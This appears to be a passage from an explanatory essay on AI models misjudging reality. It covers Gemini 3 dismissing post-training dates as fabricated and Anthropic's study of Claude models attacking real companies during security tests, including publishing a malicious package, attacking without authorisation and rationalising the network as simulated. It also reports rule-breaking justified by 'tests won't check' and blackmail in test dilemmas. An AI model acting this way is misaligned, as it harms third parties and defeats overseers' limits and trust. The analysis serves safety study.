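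Part of the rise came from the scaffold. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 per cent when the scaffold also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3 to 85.1 per cent by adding a memory and a program that modelled each game, although the two tests allowed different budgets.

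When its reasoning was preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. Its notes reduced each game to a few symbols and rules. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This looks much like the first two conditions in Amayuelas et al. The gap between Astra's two scores is relevant to the fourth, because what the model had learned was less useful when only its notes were kept. The games don't test the third, because a player has to gather information to win, whether or not it is interested in information for its own sake.

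This also makes the games an easier test of whether agents notice clues than a test with a planted solution. A player with no instructions has to treat every change on the screen as a possible clue. The agents on AppWorld had a clear task and a routine that often worked, so they could make progress without investigating why the help page listed a command called "solution".

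## Gemini 3 and dates after its training data

Google's language model Gemini 3 often dismissed news from after its training as fake. This is explaining away, one of the five listed responses, whereas the coding agents mostly failed to react to the planted answers. Gemini started from a strong belief that the year was still 2024, like the agent that was 99 per cent sure its bridge never moved.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's training data included nothing after 2024. When Karpathy told it the date, it accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed details in the images as supposed evidence.

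Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's Google Search tool. With search on, Gemini looked up the headlines he had shown it, such as the delay of the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, found that they were true, and apologised.

This was a single conversation, and the published account comes from Karpathy. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that other users described similar arguments with language models, for example about who was in office. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a forum post from April 2025, a user found that the previous model's reasoning had attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When challenged, the model apologised and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

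### Doubtful reasoning, sensible answers

Turning on search didn't always remove the doubts. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026) contains extracts from Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in February 2026, when the model could search the web.

| Question | How the reasoning treated the search results |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | As satire or an alternate reality |
| Which language models are at the frontier? | As speculation about fictional future models |
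| Did the vice president host *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House? | As "almost certainly simulated", probably for a test |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | As a fictional setting or a request for predictions |

In the third case, the prompt gave the correct date, and the model took this as further evidence that it was being tested. It still answered the first question correctly, and jefftk found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it first spent a lot of time and text building hypothetical scenarios.

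The doubts can do more harm when a model relies on its own knowledge. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes a Gemini coding agent that offered to add references to a website. None of the links worked, and the agent's explanation was that it had treated 2026 as the future. This may not be the real cause, since models also make up links to older material.

A forum post describes a milder case, in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed "Claude Sonnet 5" to "Claude Sonnet 3.5" while tidying up a user's speech transcripts, without stating any doubt. It replaced the unfamiliar name with one from its training data, which is closer to restoring the expected state than to explaining the name away.

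### How Google DeepMind traced the doubts

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) traced the behaviour to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, a model learns to imitate example responses, often written by another model called the teacher.

The team gave Gemini 800 prompts asking it to summarise documents dated 2026. A second language model counted the responses in which the reasoning or the summary expressed doubt that it was really 2026. A response with a good summary could still be counted if its reasoning called the document fictional.

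Gemini 3 Flash expressed such doubts after supervised fine-tuning, but Olmo 3, an open model, did not. The two models differed in their earlier training, their fine-tuning prompts and the responses to those prompts. To separate the effects of these differences, the team took the version of Gemini 3 Flash from before any fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 of Olmo's prompts, varying only the source of the responses.

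The doubts remained when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the team used Olmo's original responses, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave the same pattern. Since the underlying model and the prompts were the same each time, the responses must account for the difference.

When the team then trained on random mixtures of the two sets of responses, the rate of doubt rose smoothly with the share written by Gemini. For example, if training only on Gemini's responses had produced doubt in 40 per cent of summaries and training only on Olmo's in none, an even mixture would have produced it in about 20 per cent.

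A more selective mixture had a much larger effect. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date, and the team treated these prompts separately from the rest.

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Doubts about 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Removed | Gemini's | Yes, almost as before |

Replacing about 7 per cent of the responses removed the behaviour, while deleting the same examples hardly changed it. After deletion, the model has no examples of how to treat a date, and it seems to generalise from the rest of Gemini's responses. Google DeepMind is unsure how this happens. The remaining responses may contain milder hints of doubt, or the model may infer what kind of assistant would have written them and imitate that assistant on dates too. Either way, the finding resembles the one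 in CoinRun, where the agent learned something from a few levels with a moved coin that it couldn't learn from any number of ordinary levels.

### Three explanations

Gemini 3 Flash's knowledge ends in January 2025, according to Google's prompt-writing guide, *プロンプト設計戦略*. Its training data about late 2025 and 2026 was therefore nearly all forecasts, plans or fiction, and a genuine news report from 2026 resembles fiction. This probably explains why the model treats the current year as 2024. It doesn't by itself explain the suspicion the model expresses, because the same underlying model stopped expressing doubts after imitating different responses.

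Another explanation is reinforcement learning on artificial tasks. A model trained on many such tasks might learn to treat anything odd as a test, and some of the reasoning that jefftk published fits this. But Gemini models already expressed doubts about the date after only supervised fine-tuning. A companion post from Google DeepMind, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, compared models at that stage with the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The two groups behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests, including how often they recognised that they were being evaluated.

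Reinforcement learning could still be indirectly responsible. It might have given an earlier Gemini model the habit, and later models could then have learned it from that model's responses. Google DeepMind notes that a behaviour is easier to transfer to later models once a teacher model has acquired it, for example through reinforcement learning. Its experiments don't show how the first teacher acquired this habit.

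The remaining suggestion is that Gemini learned to be suspicious from training against manipulation, such as an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page. Its accusation that Karpathy was playing a trick fits this explanation well, but nobody has tested the explanation directly. In the closest test, the team swapped the responses to 210 prompts where Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer. This changed the doubts about the date no more than swapping the same number at random would have. The result is weak evidence, because 210 prompts are only 2 per cent of the data and refusing a harmful request is different from suspecting a forgery. Swapping the responses to 2,327 prompts where one of the models had mentioned that it might be in a simulation had no special effect either, which is stronger evidence that the doubts don't come from a general suspicion of simulations.

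The evidence therefore best supports the view that Gemini both got the wrong year from old text and learned from a teacher's responses to express suspicion when a document contradicted that year. Supervised fine-tuning scores a model on how closely it matches its examples, so if the teacher expressed doubt, Gemini would have scored better by doing the same.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post found in a quick test that two of Google's open Gemma models also rejected dates after their training data, but not much more than Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If that holds up, the behavior is less specific to Gemini than the post suggests, and the speculative text in all these models' training data may matter more.

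### Reporting the year and using it

The obvious remedy is to tell the model the date. Google recommends including instructions that remind Gemini 3 Flash that the year is 2026 and ask it to follow the stated date when it writes search queries. Users disagree about whether this works. In *Time craziness from the past*, a forum thread about Gemini 2.5, one person reports that the model correctly used the date to work out how many days an experiment had left to run, while another says it ignored the stated date when asked what day it was.

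Part of the difficulty may be that a model has more than one notion of the current year. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured two of them:

1. The reported year is the average answer to ten prompts that ask for the current year.
2. The implied year comes from verb tenses. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there", "In 1961 there" and so on, and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The implied year is the first one for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past forms.

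In 13 models that had not yet been fine-tuned, the implied year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. Counting which tenses accompany which years in the training text gave similar results. This supports the idea that models learn from ordinary text to treat later years as the future. The reported year varied widely with the wording of the prompt until supervised fine-tuning made it consistent.

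The researchers then told models "The current year is [year]" for every year from 1900 to 2250. They had fine-tuned the first model in the table with a year stated in its instructions, so that it could learn to use the stated year.

| Model | Reported the stated year | Verb tenses implied the stated year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
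| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

These figures count only exact matches, but near misses don't explain the smallest model's low score. The model's verb tenses always implied a year between 2019 and 2030, whatever year the prompt stated. Without the special fine-tuning, it gave the right year only 50.7 per cent of the time, and its tenses matched that year 1.4 per cent of the time.

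Stronger methods also failed to make the year the model reported match the year its tenses implied. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to all the years in the fine-tuning examples, the model reported the year as 2223, but its tenses still implied 2022. When they edited the network's weights directly, the implied year moved to within six years of the target in all eight attempts, but the reported year stayed at 2022 or 2023. The two years also seem to depend on different parts of the network's computation. The tense depends mainly on how the network processes the year in the sentence, much as it recalls a fact about a person from the person's name. The researchers found no consistent mechanism behind the reported year.

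A model can therefore repeat a fact it has been told without changing other behaviour that should depend on that fact. Verb tense is a narrow example, and the study didn't test Gemini or look at consequential actions. But it suggests how a model could correctly give the year as 2026 and still write search queries suited to 2024, the problem Google's reminder addresses. The reverse can also happen, as when Gemini rejected the date in its reasoning but relied on it in its answer. Asking a model what year it is thus reveals little about how it will use the date.

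### When suspicion is reasonable

A model that believed every date it was given would be easy to mislead, because some of what it reads about the date is false. In May 2025, Android Authority (2025) reported that the AI summaries in Google's search engine were telling people it was 2024. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) deals with outdated documents that lead models to abandon correct answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention attackers who state a false year to trigger harmful behaviour hidden in a model.

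How much to doubt a date depends on the starting probability and on how easily someone could have faked the evidence. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 per cent to the year being 2025. A user then shows it news articles from 2025, which the model would certainly expect to see if the year were 2025, and would see 5 per cent of the time otherwise, because some users make things up. Bayes' rule raises the probability to

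0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17 per cent.

The model should still treat the articles as probably fake. If it had started at 90 per cent, the same articles would have raised the probability to 99.4 per cent.

Search results are harder for a user to fake. If the model would see them only once in 10,000 times when the year wasn't 2025, they would raise the probability that it is 2025 from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. This may be why Gemini accepted the date once Karpathy turned on search. But if the model thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody is simulating its entire surroundings, including matching search results, the probability cannot rise above 17 per cent however many searches it runs. The reasoning that jefftk published, which treated even the correct date as a sign of a test, has this form.

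Gemini's main error was starting with too low a probability that the date was later than its training data. Companies release a model months after its training data ends, and people use it for months or years after that. A model that took this into account would give later dates a high probability, so it would need little evidence to accept that the year was 2025. It could still require stronger evidence for claims that are improbable for other reasons.

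A model that is still unsure can choose its action by considering the consequences of being wrong. Treating a fictional document as real while summarizing it usually does no harm. Treating something real as fictional can be much more serious when the model can act, as when a Claude model mistook a real network for a simulation.

Instructions can also override the model's suspicion. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as by stating that crabs have never existed. It recommends telling the model to treat the supplied text as the only source of truth. That instruction should stop the model from rejecting true news, but it also tells the model to accept a false document.

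### Later Gemini models

The behaviour continued at least into Gemini 3.1. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed doubts about 2026 more often than the copies of Gemini 3 Flash that had learned from its responses. Whether Gemini 4 still does so is unknown. A lack of complaints wouldn't show that the behaviour had stopped, because the doubts often appear only in the reasoning, and most users read only the answer.

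Running the same 800 prompts on Gemini 4 might not settle the question either. If its training data includes news from 2026, Gemini 4 could pass the test without having learned to accept dates beyond its training, because documents from that year would no longer be unfamiliar. A fair test would need documents written after Gemini 4's training data ends.

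## Claude's security tests: a real network taken for a simulation

Gemini's doubts about dates mostly wasted its reasoning, but a similar mistake harmed other organisations in 2026. Four of Anthropic's models broke into their computers during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents that September.

Each model was doing a capture-the-flag challenge, which required it to retrieve a piece of data from a target machine. Anthropic told it in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The prompt also didn't list the systems the model was allowed to attack. The models began with a false belief from a source they had good reason to trust, and later encountered a lot of evidence against it.

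| Model | How it treated the evidence | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Mostly called the internet a simulation | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Tested the question and concluded that it was in a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Accepted that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | The target stopped responding |
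| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took the machines it found for part of the exercise | It ran out of tokens |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, bringing the total to seven. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic identifies two faults in these runs, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and a reckless model tends to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

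### How Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

The Mythos 5 run worries Anthropic most. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model had noted that the site's defences against bots seemed "like the REAL internet" and that uploading to the real PyPI would not be okay. One action later, it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account, reports that one of the model's reasons was that the systems' calendars showed 2026. This resembles Gemini's disbelief about dates. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

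To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each output from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. In 72 per cent it described the outputs as part of the simulation, and in 27 per cent it did not address whether they were real.

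Part of that gap is reasonable, because the copies hadn't been told they were in a simulation. Suppose each output is four times as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. A model that starts 99 per cent sure it is in a simulation should raise its probability of being on a real system only from 1 to 4 per cent after one output, but to 91 per cent after five independent outputs. As with Gemini's search results, a designer could have faked all the outputs together, so a sensible model could keep believing it was in a simulation for longer.

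That defence can't explain why Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge a possible real-world effect as the run went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, at about action 70, it said they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. The rate fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. If most of the outputs pointed to a real network, as the copies thought, the rate should have risen.

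The answers also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time in ordinary follow-up questions and 27 per cent when the researchers described its answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7 per cent of these cases, and in 56 per cent it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated.

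In one of these exchanges, Claude put the probability that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent or less when asked why it was proceeding. Even the lower figures don't justify its actions. By the same rule as for abstention, continuing at 5 per cent makes sense only if attacking a real system is less than 19 times as bad as completing the exercise is good. At 1 per cent the limit is 99 times, and an attack on strangers is surely worse than that.

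### What changed its words and what changed its actions

Anthropic then edited the transcript at chosen points and ran the model again from there, a method called resampling. In one test, the researchers added signs that the network was real, such as details of genuine security certificates, or signs that it was fake. They did this at two points, before the model had done anything harmful and when it was about to commit to its plan.

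At the second point, adding signs of a real network led the model to write that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays whether the added signs pointed to a real network or a fake one, or no signs were added. In one replay it described the site as either real or a very complete simulation, and added that it was "proceeding regardless".

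A plain statement worked much better. The researchers added a line to an earlier output saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Neither of the simplest explanations fits these results well. If Mythos 5 had been indifferent to real harm, the plain statement shouldn't have stopped it. If it had been weighing the probability of harm, the weaker signs should have made it somewhat more careful. It behaved more like a model that would stop only when it could no longer describe its target as simulated.

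Anthropic suspected that the model kept going partly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the next action.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

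They call this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the runs of Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. The effect may have contributed to the biased reasoning, because each step that treated the network as fake gave the model more text to continue in the same way. A more modest explanation is that, if the turns after the reminder came from the original run, they showed the model an assistant that had already ignored the instruction, so it may have inferred that the instruction didn't matter.

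The original prompt made a claim, "You do not have internet access." If a model finds a connection, it can still hold on to that claim by deciding that the internet is a simulation. The reminder instead gives an instruction, "You should not access the internet," which still applies if the model finds a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to use instructions for this reason, and to check that every challenge has a solution.

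### A model that investigated and reached the wrong answer

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its network was real, but the internal research model, which Anthropic expects to be similarly capable, did. That model's target shut down automatically partway through the exercise, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. It spent about 50,000 tokens running checks and discussing the results.

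The evidence that the network was real was mixed. The security certificates matched genuine ones, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. A separate copy of the model classified 66 per cent of the evidence as signs of a real network. The model in the run classified 31 per cent that way and 38 per cent as signs of a simulation, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. When the researchers replayed this stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75 per cent of the time, so the original mistake was not just chance.

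Investigating didn't stop the model from mistaking the real network for a simulation, because it judged the results by a standard that favoured carrying on. It was more open about this bias than Mythos 5. When the researchers pointed out that it had explained away signs of a real network, it admitted at least some bias in every answer, and in 28 per cent of them it also concluded that the network was real.

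After attacking an unrelated company, the model recognised the company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped. But in replays from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 12 stretches. If the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

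The evidence did somewhat influence this model. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, but it always did when they started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real. When they replayed its earlier investigation with unambiguous evidence of a real network, it attacked nothing but always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

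### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the intended target, then found a real company with almost the same name. It had no doubt that this was a real website with real users. When asked, it said the company was real 89 per cent of the time and said it had authorisation 75 per cent of the time. Its usual explanation was that the company had probably arranged this with the organisers, since the site was reachable from the exercise.

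The model almost never examined that assumption. In its reasoning, it questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays. Yet when the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it had none. In answer to another question, it put the probability that the company had nothing to do with the exercise at 25 per cent on average. Under the earlier rule, continuing at that probability makes sense only if an unauthorised attack is less than three times as bad as completing the exercise is good.

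Anthropic confirmed with edited transcripts that permission mattered more to this model than reality.

| Evidence added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still interacted with the site |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | about 67% |
| A notice from the site forbidding access | about 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

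With the site's notice, nearly all the remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already believed it was.

### Models that had no way to stop

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, realised that it could no longer solve the task, and used a command to quit. The command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's system. It never called its surroundings simulated or questioned whether it had permission.

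The internal research model might also have stopped if it had been able to. Anthropic replayed its run with an extra instruction that let it end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason to think the environment had failed. It then quit every time within four turns of losing its target. When the replay started from the point where the model had been discussing whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40 per cent of the time.

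An agent's response to strange evidence depends partly on the actions its designers allow. If a model working to complete its task has no way to abandon the exercise, it can either do nothing until its budget runs out and fail the task, or find a reason to treat something else as a target.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. On that account, the models had taken the real systems for simulations, arguably with good reason, and had carried out the exercise as instructed. The company was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped on its own.

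Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was Claude's own statements. Later experiments weakened both parts of the account. Mythos 5's statements about the simulation changed with the evidence while its actions stayed the same, so the stated belief can't have been what mainly controlled its actions. The research model's decision to stop also turned out to be rare.

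The new account also has weaknesses. A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it, and the model's answers changed with the wording of the questions. Edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and a model replayed from midway may continue harmful behaviour already in the text. Other language models classified most of the outputs, and people could check only some of those judgements.

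Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with a tool that describes it in sentences. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of those the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The mismatch might reflect hidden doubt, but the tool's descriptions can contain fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts are more convincing, because a grader that makes the same errors in both conditions will still usually detect a difference.

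All of this comes from a company's study of its own models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed in September to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is not a substitute for that investigation, because it relied only on the company's internal risk report from August and the company could veto its publication.

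### Do newer models behave better?

To test models from the beginning of a run, Anthropic built simulated challenges that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving someone, in 82 per cent of runs. The newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

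In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had described something about the situation as fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. The whole challenge was simulated, so this time the models were right that something was fake. That makes it hard to tell from such a test whether a model would be careful on a real network or would call that network fake.

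In a separate incident, UK AI Security Institute testers deliberately allowed Mythos 5 internet access, and the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because training improved them or because they recognised that they were under evaluation. If training caused the improvement, it should carry over to a real network that a model doesn't take for a test, but if the models were responding to the evaluation, it should not.

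### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. It measured the bias by scoring models on 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 for the best behaviour to 10 for the worst. Most older Claude models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, though Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 but took severely harmful actions in only 21 per cent of the simulated challenges, so biased reasoning can't fully explain the harm.

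Milder forms did appear during reinforcement learning. An automated classifier looked for episodes in which a model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. It flagged 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0 per cent late. The rate stayed at about 2.5 to 3 per cent for three of the five models the company examined. The most common argument, in 42 per cent of the flagged episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. The argument that the situation wasn't real appeared in only 0.5 per cent.

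Because the rates didn't rise, Anthropic concludes that its training environments probably don't directly reward biased reasoning. This is reasonable but not decisive, since a few environments could reward it without a visible rise in the average, and the classifier could detect only what a model wrote down. If a flawed task rewards a forbidden shortcut, training will also strengthen a written argument that the shortcut was allowed.

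A narrower search found behaviour closer to the incident. In some tasks with mock websites, a flaw made the intended solution unavailable, and models sometimes guessed passwords or invented data, justifying this on the grounds that the site was simulated. In the affected groups of tasks, Mythos 5 did this in about 0.65 per cent of episodes early in training and 0.14 per cent late. The early rate was far above the other models' late-training rates.

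In those tasks the sites were simulated. Anthropic points out that many training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. This assumption didn't reduce the model's reward in training, just as running right didn't reduce the CoinRun agent's reward while the coin stayed at the right-hand end. The cases differ in that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence of a real network, while the CoinRun agent apparently didn't represent the coin at all.

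An experiment with deliberately flawed training gives stronger evidence that rewards can produce reckless behaviour. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. The model attacked in 38 per cent of runs in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the company Hugging Face, while Anthropic's eight production models never did. The experiment didn't measure biased reasoning separately, and the model's training was much more flawed than that of any production model.

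The best evidence for a remedy comes from training on tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model earns reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider range of these alignment environments.

| Version of Mythos 5 | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | about 5.2 |
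| Final released model | about 4.1 |
| Copy with more alignment environments | about 2.8 |

The company had made one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments and another without them. The second version's rewards also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. This version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now believes that removing the environments was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

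### Which alignment training carries over

No company can train a model on every situation where it might misread the evidence, so what the model learns has to carry over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of example responses.

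| Training examples | Misaligned actions on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The model declines similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 3% |
| The model advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The first two sets of examples taught the model to do the right thing in situations much like the test, but the reasons accounted for most of the improvement. The advice examples worked at least as well, even though they were ordinary conversations and the test required the model to act on its own with tools. They also improved behaviour on a broader set of alignment tests. Their quality mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19 per cent.

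Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless. That is an easier test than reinforcement learning on flawed tasks that reward cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat on such tasks.

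Training on scenarios close to the test carried over much less to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic about alignment training in general, writing that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

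The security tests support some of that pessimism. Kutasov and colleagues report that the company had used their methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 presumably received some version of them. Opus 4.7 could explain when asked that it had no permission, but it didn't raise the question itself during hours of work on a task it couldn't otherwise complete.
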